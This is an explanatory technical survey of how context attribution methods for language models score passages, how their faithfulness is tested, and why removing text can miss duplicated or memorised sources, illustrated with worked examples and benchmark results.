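# How to test whether context attribution methods are faithful: known-source labels, consistency measures and their limits

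## What context attribution methods claim and how they compute it

Many systems built on large language models give the model text along with the question, such as search results, a contract or a manual. Context attribution is the task of scoring each piece of that text by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Engineers use the scores to find the passage that led to a wrong statement, or to detect instructions an attacker planted in a web page. Users may only want to know where an answer came from.

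Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe a typical example in *ContextCite*. They gave Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, a set of short documents and asked which artist had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The model answered Steven Wilson and named the album, *Grace for Drowning*. Their tool, ContextCite, scored the sentences in the documents. The sentence that introduces the album as Wilson's second solo record scored highest, at 1.82, followed by the sentence with its 2011 release date, at 1.79. A sentence from Wilson's biography scored 1.71, and the one that lists King Crimson among his collaborators scored 1.46. Scoring these four sentences highest amounts to claiming that they did more than any others to produce the model's answer.

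The *context* is all the text the model receives along with the question. A *segment* is a unit of the context that gets a score. The user chooses whether segments are sentences, passages or whole documents. An *attribution score* is the number a method assigns to a segment for a given answer, and a higher number means a larger contribution.

"Contribution" is harder to define because a model can also answer from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes in-context knowledge, which the model takes from the text it is given, from in-weight knowledge, which it learned in training. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) The paper's example is a documentation page for pandas, a Python library for handling tables, stating that the command `df.append()` works in version 1.x. A model may get this right from the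 page, from training, or from both, and what it learned in training can hide the page's effect. So "this segment contributed" can mean either that the segment's text changed the answer or that the answer uses knowledge found in the segment, even if the model learned it in training.

### Text that caused an answer and text that supports it

Researchers used "attribution" for two different things before anyone applied it to contexts. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave them separate names in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. *Corroborative attribution* finds text that supports the answer. They define it as a yes-or-no relation between a claim and a text, and list three common ways of deciding whether it holds: the claim appears in the text word for word, paraphrases the text, or follows logically from it. The relation doesn't depend on the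 model, so the same texts would support the same answer if a different model wrote it.

*Contributive attribution* finds text that caused a model's answer, so it is always relative to that model. Worledge and colleagues first defined it for training data, comparing the model with one trained without a particular document. In an appendix, they extend it to contexts by comparing the model's answer with the one it would have given if a segment had not been in its input.

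Context attribution methods have mostly measured the difference by comparing how probable the original answer is with and without the text. Their scores can therefore respond to a change of wording as well as to a change of content. Worledge and colleagues recommend work on another measure, which compares the meanings of the answers given with and without the text. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the original claim no longer follows from the new answer, and the document counts as a contributor. If the answer becomes 3,475,000 metres, the document does not count, however far the probability of the original wording has fallen.

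The passages that cause a model's statement can differ from the passages that support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a sentence and states something false. A contributive method should return the misread sentence, but a corroborative method has nothing to return because nothing in the context supports the statement. In the pandas example, if the model answered purely from training, the page supports the answer but did not cause it. In the King Crimson case, the top sentences support the answer and, according to ContextCite, also caused it. Such cases are common, which makes it easy to mistake a good list of supporting passages for a good account of what caused the model's answer.

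### True of the model or convincing to a reader

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a second distinction, between an explanation's *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and its *plausibility*, or how convincing people find it. In one example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

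Jacovi and Goldberg argue against letting people rate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Ratings therefore measure plausibility. Usefulness is not good evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities that each need their own evaluation.

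Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so critics can always find an input on which it differs from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think that continuing to collect such counterexamples is unproductive, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

Plausible explanations are especially easy to mistake for faithful ones in context attribution. A highlighted sentence that contains the exact words of the answer is a highly plausible explanation, whether or not the model used it.

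### Removing one segment at a time

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, $p(R \mid C, Q)$, where $R$ is the answer, $C$ the context and $Q$ the question. To see how the answer depends on the context, a researcher can alter $C$, append the original answer and recompute its probability, without having the model generate a new answer.

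The simplest score follows directly. The *leave-one-out score* of segment $s_i$ is the fall in the answer's log-probability when that segment alone is missing:

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means removing the segment halves the probability of the answer, and a score of 2.3 means removing it cuts the probability to a tenth. A score of zero means no change, and a negative score means the answer became more likely without the segment.

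The drawback is that the method needs one pass through the model for the full context and one more for every segment. TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, supplies whole Wikipedia articles as context. The contexts that Cohen-Wang and colleagues sampled from it have 166 sentences on average, so scoring a single answer sentence by sentence takes an average of 167 passes.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce the cost with four shortcuts, which a user can combine.

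- **Caching.** In the usual kind of language model, the intermediate results for a token depend only on the tokens before it. When segment 50 is missing, everything up to segment 49 is the same as in the full run, and the computer can reuse it. This saves about half the work and, rounding aside, leaves the scores unchanged.
- **Paragraphs first.** The method removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the largest effect, and scores sentences only within those. From ten paragraphs it might keep two. The shortcut assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences.
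- **A smaller model.** A model with 8 billion parameters can stand in for one with 70 billion from the same family. It processes the large model's answer and supplies the probabilities.
- **Pruning.** The small model discards unpromising segments, and the large model scores the rest.

Of AttriBoT's techniques, only caching gives exact leave-one-out scores. When a smaller model computes the scores, they strictly describe that model rather than the one that wrote the answer, and the smaller model may have learned less in training. Liu and colleagues judge an approximation by whether it identifies the segments with outstandingly high leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect AttriBoT would reproduce any errors in the leave-one-out method.

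### Removing many segments at random

ContextCite generates random *ablations*, versions of the context in which each segment is kept or removed with equal probability, so each ablation removes about half the context. It represents an ablation as a list $v$, with a 1 for each segment kept and a 0 for each segment removed. For each list, it computes $f(v)$, the probability that the model assigns to the original answer given only the segments that were kept.

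It then looks for a simple rule that predicts this probability from the list. A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, which makes it awkward to fit with a straight line, so ContextCite first converts it to a logit, the logarithm of the odds:

$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

The rule itself is a weighted sum. Each segment has a weight $w_i$, and the prediction for an ablation is a constant $b$ plus the weights of the segments present. ContextCite picks the weights by LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero:

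$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big( g(v_j) - b - \sum_{i} w_i v_{ji} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |w_i|$$

Here $n$ is the number of ablations, $v_{ji}$ records whether segment $i$ was present in ablation $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. Wilson's album sentence had a score of 1.82, so according to the fitted rule, including it multiplies the odds of the answer by $e^{1.82}$, or about six.

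The penalty reduces the number of ablations the method needs. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked a question about the weather in Antarctica with a context of 98 sentences. Fitting 98 unknown weights would ordinarily take at least 98 measurements, but they used 32. This works because an answer usually depends on a handful of sentences. If $k$ of $d$ segments matter, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, so a much longer context requires only a few more. In the Antarctica example, two sentences carried nearly all the effect, and the measured logits fell into four clusters, with both sentences present, only the first, only the second, or neither. Removing both lowered the logit by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, a pattern that a weighted sum can describe.

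Some answers depend on two segments that work only in combination, or on two that can replace each other, and a weighted sum has no term for either case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few ablations to see whether the weighted sum predicts their effects. Trinh and colleagues, who later tested ContextCite and three other methods, write the fit with the log-probability instead of the logit, which matters when comparing numbers across papers.

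### Necessity, sufficiency and shared credit

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) give an example of segments that work in combination. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, another states that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model generates the conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie. The conclusion depends on both passages, so it has no basis if either one is removed or supplied alone.

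Each passage is *necessary*, meaning that the model no longer gets the answer right without it, but only the two together are *sufficient*, meaning that the model can get the answer right from them alone. Leave-one-out measures something close to necessity, so it correctly scores both passages highly. The *standalone score*, which is the probability of the answer when the model is given only one segment, measures something close to sufficiency, so it is correctly low for both passages.

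The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, offers a compromise. Imagine adding the segments to an empty context one by one, in random order, and crediting each with the improvement at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value is a segment's average credit over all possible orders. For a context of $n$ segments and a value function $v(S)$, which measures how well the subset $S$ produces the answer, it is

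$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{s_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{s_i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Let $v$ be 1 when the model can reach the conclusion about Alice and 0 when it cannot. The passage added second gets all the credit, and each passage is second in half the orders, so each gets one half. An exact calculation for one sentence among 98 would require a model run for each of the $2^{97}$ subsets of the other sentences, which is too many to be practical.

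### Shapley values from nearest neighbours

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, avoid those runs by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor, for which an exact calculation is feasible. They first build an index of the context. For each token, an embedding model (a network that turns text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists) encodes the words before that token. The index stores this encoding, called the *hidden state*, with the token itself.

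To explain one token of the answer, the method encodes the question plus the answer so far and finds the $K$ stored hidden states closest to it. Each neighbour adds weight to the token that follows it, and closer neighbours add more. The value function $v(S)$ is 1 if the neighbours available in subset $S$ give at least as much weight to the token the model wrote as to all other tokens, and 0 otherwise. With $K = 1$, the setting Xiao and colleagues use in their experiments, $v(S)$ is 1 exactly when the token that follows the closest neighbour in $S$ is the one the model wrote.

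Suppose there are two context tokens and only one matches the answer token. If the matching token is the closer neighbour, it gets a Shapley value of 1 and the other gets 0. If the non-matching token is closer, it makes the vote wrong whenever it is present, so the matching token gets one half and the non-matching token gets minus one half. The method scores a whole segment by adding up the values of its tokens over all the answer tokens of interest. The version that Trinh and colleagues tested takes its hidden states from the last layer of the language model under study and sets negative values to zero before adding.

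Under this design, a context token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token, so a passage that says "a dozen" receives none towards an answer of "12". The method also never runs the language model on a reduced context. Xiao and colleagues calculate exactly how much each token matters to a nearest-neighbour vote, but this does not show that the token matters as much to the language model.

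### Searching a long context

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for contexts of hundreds of passages. They cite an incident in which Google's AI search summaries recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The system had retrieved a joke comment from Reddit, and the practical problem is to find that comment among many other texts.

TracLLM splits the context in half and keeps halving the pieces until it has more than $K$ groups, where $K$ is the number of passages the user wants returned. It scores each group as a unit, keeps the best $K$, halves those and scores again, until every remaining group is a single passage. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, the search starts from eight groups of 25 and reaches single passages in the sixth round, having scored at most 58 groups. Dropped passages get a score of zero. This search saves computation but can miss an important passage, because a passage whose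 group scores poorly in the first round is never scored again.

Any scoring method can do the work inside the loop, including leave-one-out, the standalone score and an estimate of the Shapley value from random orders. For the Shapley estimate, Wang and colleagues average only the largest fifth or so of a group's credits, because in the Alice example a passage that happens to arrive first earns nothing and drags its own average down. They also combine methods by taking the highest score that any of them gives. Trinh and colleagues run TracLLM in this form, with two ingredients:

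$$s_i = \max\big(2 \cdot \text{LOO}_i,\; \text{standalone}_i\big)$$

The standalone term here is how much the answer's log-probability rises when the model gets only that segment instead of no context. A segment can therefore score highly because it is nearly necessary or because it is nearly sufficient, and the final score alone is not enough to tell which.

Suppose the model gives the answer exactly when all the passages in some set are present, or exactly when at least one of them is. Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values then returns the whole set, provided $K$ is at least the size of the set. In both cases the model doesn't give the answer when the context is empty, so the guarantee doesn't cover answers the model can give from its training alone.

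### Attention and similarity as baselines

Researchers usually compare these methods with baselines that need less computation and remove nothing from the context. One baseline uses *attention weights*, which a language model computes to set how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues average these weights over all the model's layers, then add up the weights between the segment's tokens and the answer's tokens. Another baseline, *embedding similarity*, uses a separate network to encode the segment and the answer, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two encodings. This score would be the same whichever model had written the answer, so it is closer to corroboration than to cause by the definitions of Worledge and colleagues. It still often appears in the same tables as methods presented as finding causes.

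### What could serve as a check

These methods may well rank the segments differently for the same question, context and answer. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, as with Alice and Charlie, where necessity and sufficiency give opposite rankings. Some of it must be error, but the scores alone don't show which disagreements are errors. A reader can confirm that a top-ranked passage supports the answer, but this doesn't show that the model used it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two checks that delete text. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the top-ranked passages are removed. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the attribution scores predict the effect of deleting random sets of passages. But leave-one-out, AttriBoT, ContextCite and TracLLM also compute their scores by deleting text and measuring probability. An independent check needs a case in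 which someone knows where the answer came from without using an attribution method.

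## Why removing text cannot always reveal a source

Suppose a context contains two passages that state the same fact, and a user asks about that fact. The model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of the passages, and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing either passage alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so the leave-one-out score is zero for both. Yet removing both lowers the probability by 0.8.

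The Shapley value does give the passages credit. Whichever passage comes first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so

$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.9) = 0.4$$

These are differences in plain probability, which keeps the arithmetic simple. With log-probabilities, the leave-one-out scores are still zero and removing both passages gives a drop of 2.2.

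A weighted sum fitted to all four possible ablations, with no penalty on the weights, also gives each passage 0.4, because the average probability is 0.9 when A is present and 0.5 when it is absent. With $n$ copies, each has a Shapley value of $0.8/n$ but a fitted weight of $0.8/2^{n-1}$, because a copy changes the probability only when the random ablation has removed all the others. Each of five copies would get 0.16 from the Shapley value and 0.05 from the fitted sum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list repeated information as a likely failure of ContextCite.

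### Copies in real documents

Long documents often repeat facts. A report may restate a chart's figures in the text and again in the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long PDF files for which earlier annotators had marked where the answer was. In 19.5% of 154 test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere the annotators had not marked. A human check suggested that the true share was closer to a third. Among questions about financial reports, it was 14 out of 26.

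Four models then answered questions using six pages at a time, always including the marked location and a copy. Of the questions each model had answered correctly, it still got 76–94% right when the marked location was hidden, and 20–53% right when every known copy was hidden. For 41–56% of the correct answers, hiding one location left the answer correct but hiding them all made it wrong. Each model's percentages are based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect is large in all four.

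ContextCite's results matched what the arithmetic would lead us to expect. Yuan and colleagues ran it on one of the models, and the marked block of text had an average rank of 2.7 when it was the only source and 13.0 when there was a copy. With a copy present, the block's score fell to about a third of its earlier value. The scores of all the copies added up to about the score of a single source, so the score was being divided among them.

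### Memory as a copy that no deletion reaches

Now suppose the model learned the fact in training, so it answers correctly with probability 0.9 even when the context is empty. Removing any of the context leaves the probability at 0.9, so every score based on removal is zero.

| Measure | One passage | Two copies | Two copies, fact already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each passage | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
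| Standalone, each passage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each passage | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Removing every passage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model's memory acts as a third copy of the information in A and B. If a researcher could delete memory the way they delete a passage, the Shapley value would split the 0.8 three ways and give A and B about 0.27 each. But memory remains when a researcher deletes text, so removing A, B or both has no effect.

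The last column fits both a model that copies the fact from passage A, but would fall back on memory if the passage were missing, and a model that ignores the context altogether. Both models assign the answer a probability of 0.9 under every ablation, so any score computed from those probabilities is the same for both. More ablations or a better regression would not distinguish them. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gives the same explanation for its finding that deletion only weakly separates memory from context.

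Partial knowledge causes a milder version of the problem. If memory alone gives the answer a probability of 0.6, removing both passages lowers the probability by 0.3, to 0.6. This drop measures how much the context added to memory, which may be much less than how much the model used the context.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers call it *overdetermination* when two causes are each enough to produce an effect. It is a standard problem for the "but for" test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Leave-one-out applies the same test to probabilities. David Lewis based his 1973 theory of causation on but-for comparisons and later revised it substantially. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he did so partly because of doubts about a related problem called preemption.

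*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the fire, so the but-for test identifies neither as a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's original repair applies the test with other factors held fixed, if necessary at values they did not really have. Further conditions limit which of these suppositions count. If the arsonist had not dropped the match, there would have been no fire without the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match. For the two passages, this means removing B first and then testing the effect of removing A. Removing A as well lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. The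 standalone score makes the same comparison.

Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it allows other factors to be held only at their actual values. The arsonist did drop the match, so a test of the other event cannot assume that the match was not dropped. Under this definition, neither event is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is "part of" a cause. Similarly, the pair of passages is the cause of the answer, and removing both measures their joint effect.

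Preemption is closer to the problem of memory. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the but-for test fails again, although Suzy's throw is clearly the cause. Halpern adds a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle and holds it at its actual value, "does not hit". The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw.

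To treat a language model the same way, a researcher would have to remove passage A while keeping the model's memory inactive, as it was when the model read the passage. Deleting text cannot do this, because the deletion causes the model to use its memory, so the researcher would have to intervene inside the model. The alternative is to suppose that the model never learned the fact, which would require a model with different training.

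Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that holding factors fixed, which lets counterfactual theories handle overdetermination, gives wrong results in other cases, such as switches. In a case Halpern discusses, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. But if we hold fixed that the train was not on the left-hand track, it would not have arrived without the engineer's action, so flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern responds by discounting such abnormal situations, which adds a further judgement to the definition.

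### Each definition has its own correct answer

Halpern doubts that anyone can show a definition of causation to be the right one, so he aims only to show that a definition is useful. What counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. If the model of the forest fire also records whether the fire came from lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning is a cause by itself under his 2015 definition. Halpern and Pearl accept this in *Causes and Explanations* and treat every causal claim as relative to a particular model of the situation.

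Context attribution has the same difficulty. In the example without memory, both passages should score zero under the but-for definition. Halpern and Pearl's original definition counts each passage as a cause, and the 2015 version counts only the pair as a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a graded measure, responsibility, as 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other changes needed before a factor becomes decisive. A voter in an 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, since five others would have to switch first, and each of our two passages has a responsibility of 1/2.

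A test has to adopt one of these definitions, so it favours methods that use the same one. By the leave-one-out standard that Liu and colleagues use, a score of zero is right and 0.4 is an error. If an annotator marks passage A as the only source, a method that returns B looks wrong even though B would have produced the same answer.

How duplicates should be scored also depends on what the scores are for. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers two identical AI models instead of passages, and criticizes the Shapley value for giving each half the credit, because the paper's aim is to detect redundancy. But an engineer trying to find every passage that carries a false claim would want both copies to score above zero.

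How the user divides the context can also change the result. If A and B are sentences in the same document, the leave-one-out score rises from zero to 0.8 when the user scores whole documents instead of single sentences. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes more generally that scores depend on whether two closely related features count as one or two, and that the right choice isn't obvious.

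Yuan and colleagues separate three easily confused questions: whether the answer changes when one location is removed, whether it changes when every statement of the fact is removed, and which copy the model read. Removing a single passage may not change the answer, even if the model read that passage.

### The impossibility theorems

Feature attribution is the general task of scoring a machine-learning model's inputs, such as the income on a loan application or the pixels of an image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline $\mu$:

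$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take a single feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes between a baseline input and the real one.

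The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. (The proof would also work for features with more than a few discrete values.) Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour further away, as ordinary neural networks can.

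Now suppose a user wants to know from the scores whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a rise when there is one, and specificity the chance of ruling it out when there is none, each for the least favourable model. For any rule based only on the scores of a complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

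A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each. The same is true for any other pair of behaviours the user might want to tell apart.

For example, if a model $f$ has one feature, with value 1 and baseline 0, completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. This difference doesn't depend on whether $f$ is rising or falling at 1. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and changes it further away to produce any chosen score, so a rising model and a falling one can have identical scores.

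This result describes the worst case over models, so trained networks may or may not behave this badly. Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

### Whether the theorem reaches context attribution

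The theorem does not cover ContextCite, because a segment is either present or absent, which leaves no intermediate values at which to alter the model. ContextCite also isn't complete. With three copies of a fact, each gets a fitted weight of 0.2, for a total of 0.6, but removing all three causes a drop of 0.8. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly an extension of LIME, an older method that fits a weighted sum to altered inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues place LIME outside their theorem. Kernel SHAP also fits a sum to many ablations, but it weights them so that the result is the Shapley values, which are complete and linear, so fitting a sum is not enough to put a method outside the theorem.

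A method that the theorem doesn't cover is still not guaranteed to find the source, and a similar loss of information occurs with just two passages. The table shows the probability of the answer for three possible models.

| How the model uses the passages | Neither | One | Both | Fall when one is removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
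| Their effects add up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, and so are the weights of a sum fitted to all four ablations, whether the sum predicts probabilities or logits. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether removing passage A would leave the answer unchanged or nearly eliminate it.

Other impossibility results deal directly with overlapping features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary feature attribution fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the two-copy example, the pair would get 0.8. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers retraining. When two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first,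 while another produces an equally good model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking must then reverse between the two models, so no ranking can be faithful, stable across retraining and free of ties.

### Checking a method against a stated task

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly. For one such task, detecting whether the output responds to a feature, they prove that enough random queries make the error as small as desired, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. This can take many queries. In their example with ten features, detecting over 90% of the cases where the model does respond takes about 20,000.

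Some tasks in context attribution take much less computation. An editor who wants to know whether an answer would stay the same without a particular document can remove the document and run the model once, and an attribution method can be graded on how well it predicts the result. In the table of three models, this task has a different correct answer for each model, but the Shapley values are identical, so they cannot match all three.

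Testing whether an answer depends on a fact appearing anywhere in the context takes more work, because someone has to find the copies. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that found only about 55% of the pages with copies. In each of the three models they compared, hiding the copies it found still closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding every annotated one. If the answer doesn't change even then, the model may be able to give it without the context, or the detector may have missed a copy.

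Which copy the model read is a perfectly precise question too, but hiding A, B or both cannot answer it.

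## Tests that remove text and measure the answer's probability

Hiding text can still show whether an attribution method predicts how the answer changes as a result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two such tests for ContextCite, the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score, and several later papers have reused them.

### The two measures

If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ segments that a method scored highest, the *top-k drop* is

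$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q)$$

A larger drop means that the method found segments with more effect on the answer.

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests all the scores together. A researcher makes $m$ random ablations $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and records the probability $f(v_j)$ of the original answer under each. The method's prediction for an ablation is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the segments that remain, $\hat f(v_j) = \sum_i \tau_i v_{ji}$. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

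$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_j)\}, \{\hat f(v_j)\}\big) = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

$d_j$ is the difference between the ranks of ablation $j$ in the two lists, and the second formula assumes no ties. An LDS of 1 means the method put the ablations in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one. The LDS depends only on the order, so it is the same for probabilities and log-probabilities.

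Suppose a context has four segments, A to D, and the answer's log-probability without any context is −4. Segment A raises it by 2, B by 1, C by 0.5 and D by nothing, so the full context gives −0.5. Method X scores the segments 4, 1, 2 and 0, which puts B and C in the wrong order. Method Y scores them 1.1, 1, 0.9 and 0, which gets the order right but makes A, B and C look almost equally important.

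Both methods rank A first, so both have a top-1 drop of 2. With $k = 2$, method X removes A and C, for a drop of 2.5, while Y removes A and B, for a drop of 3. For the LDS, take five ablations:

| Segments kept | Log-probability of the answer | Sum of X's scores | Sum of Y's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −1.0 | 5 | 2.1 |
| A, D | −2.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| B, C | −2.5 | 3 | 1.9 |
| B, D | −3.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
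| C | −3.5 | 2 | 0.9 |

X has the last two rows in the wrong order, and Y has the second and third. In each case two ablations are off by one rank, so $\sum_j d_j^2 = 2$ and the LDS is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The top-k drop does not detect Y's mistake at any $k$, because it depends only on which segments come first. The LDS detects both mistakes but has the same value for each.

### ContextCite's evaluation in 2024

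Cohen-Wang and colleagues took up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN/DailyMail. HotpotQA's questions need facts from several documents, and CNN/DailyMail has news articles to summarise. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, wrote the answers. The researchers attributed each sentence of an answer separately and averaged the results, with $k$ set to 1, 3 and 5.

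The ContextCite paper compared its method with leave-one-out, average attention, embedding similarity and the *gradient norm*, which measures how strongly the answer's log-probability responds to tiny changes in the encoding of a segment's tokens. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all of them on both measures, and more ablations improved it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so testing only one of these models would have given a misleading picture of attention. ContextCite also beat the baselines in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

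Its LDS was lower when the segments were single words instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because an answer may depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

### The comparison in 2026

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues ran the same two measures on ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. They used larger samples of the three datasets, from 5,077 questions for TyDi QA to 13,368 articles for CNN/DailyMail, and newer models alongside Llama-3-8B. These are the results for TyDi QA:

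| Method | LDS, Llama-3-8B | LDS, Qwen3-8B | LDS, Qwen3-32B | Top-1 drop, Llama-3-8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3-8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 64.2 | 61.7 | 40.9 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 38.9 | 99.8 | 41.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 17.3 | 50.2 | 19.6 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 11.2 | 49.8 | 6.5 |

A drop of 64 means that the answer became about $10^{28}$ times less likely. Drops this large are possible because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so small drops on each token of a long answer can add up to a large total. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the average log-likelihood instead. On one dataset, it reports top-3 drops of 0.92 for its own method, 0.88 for SHAP and 0.80 for ContextCite. These are not comparable with the drops in the table,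 although both papers cite the same definition.

Trinh and colleagues also tested smaller samples from two more datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and AttriBoT had the highest top-1 drop in 12. The three exceptions are all on Llama-3-8B. The largest is the one in the table, where AttriBoT's drop is 38.9 and ContextCite's is 64.2. No method can score higher than exact leave-one-out on this measure, so AttriBoT's approximation must have missed the most influential sentence in many of these examples.

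On Qwen3-8B, ContextCite has a nearly perfect LDS of 0.96, but its top-1 drop is far below AttriBoT's. A likely reason is that the two measures remove text differently. ContextCite learns from contexts with about half the sentences missing, and the LDS also tests it on random ablations, whereas the top-1 drop removes one sentence from an otherwise complete context. On the same model and dataset, TokenShapley has an LDS of only 0.56, but removing its top five sentences lowers the log-probability by 140, compared with 120 for ContextCite's top five.

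### Methods that resemble their tests

Some of these rankings follow from how the measures work. A method's top-1 drop is the leave-one-out score of the segment it ranks first. Leave-one-out ranks the segment with the highest such score first, so no other method can have a larger top-1 drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call it an "oracle" for $k = 1$. This guarantee doesn't hold for larger $k$, because removing segments together can have an effect that removing any one of them alone does not, as when two segments state the same fact.

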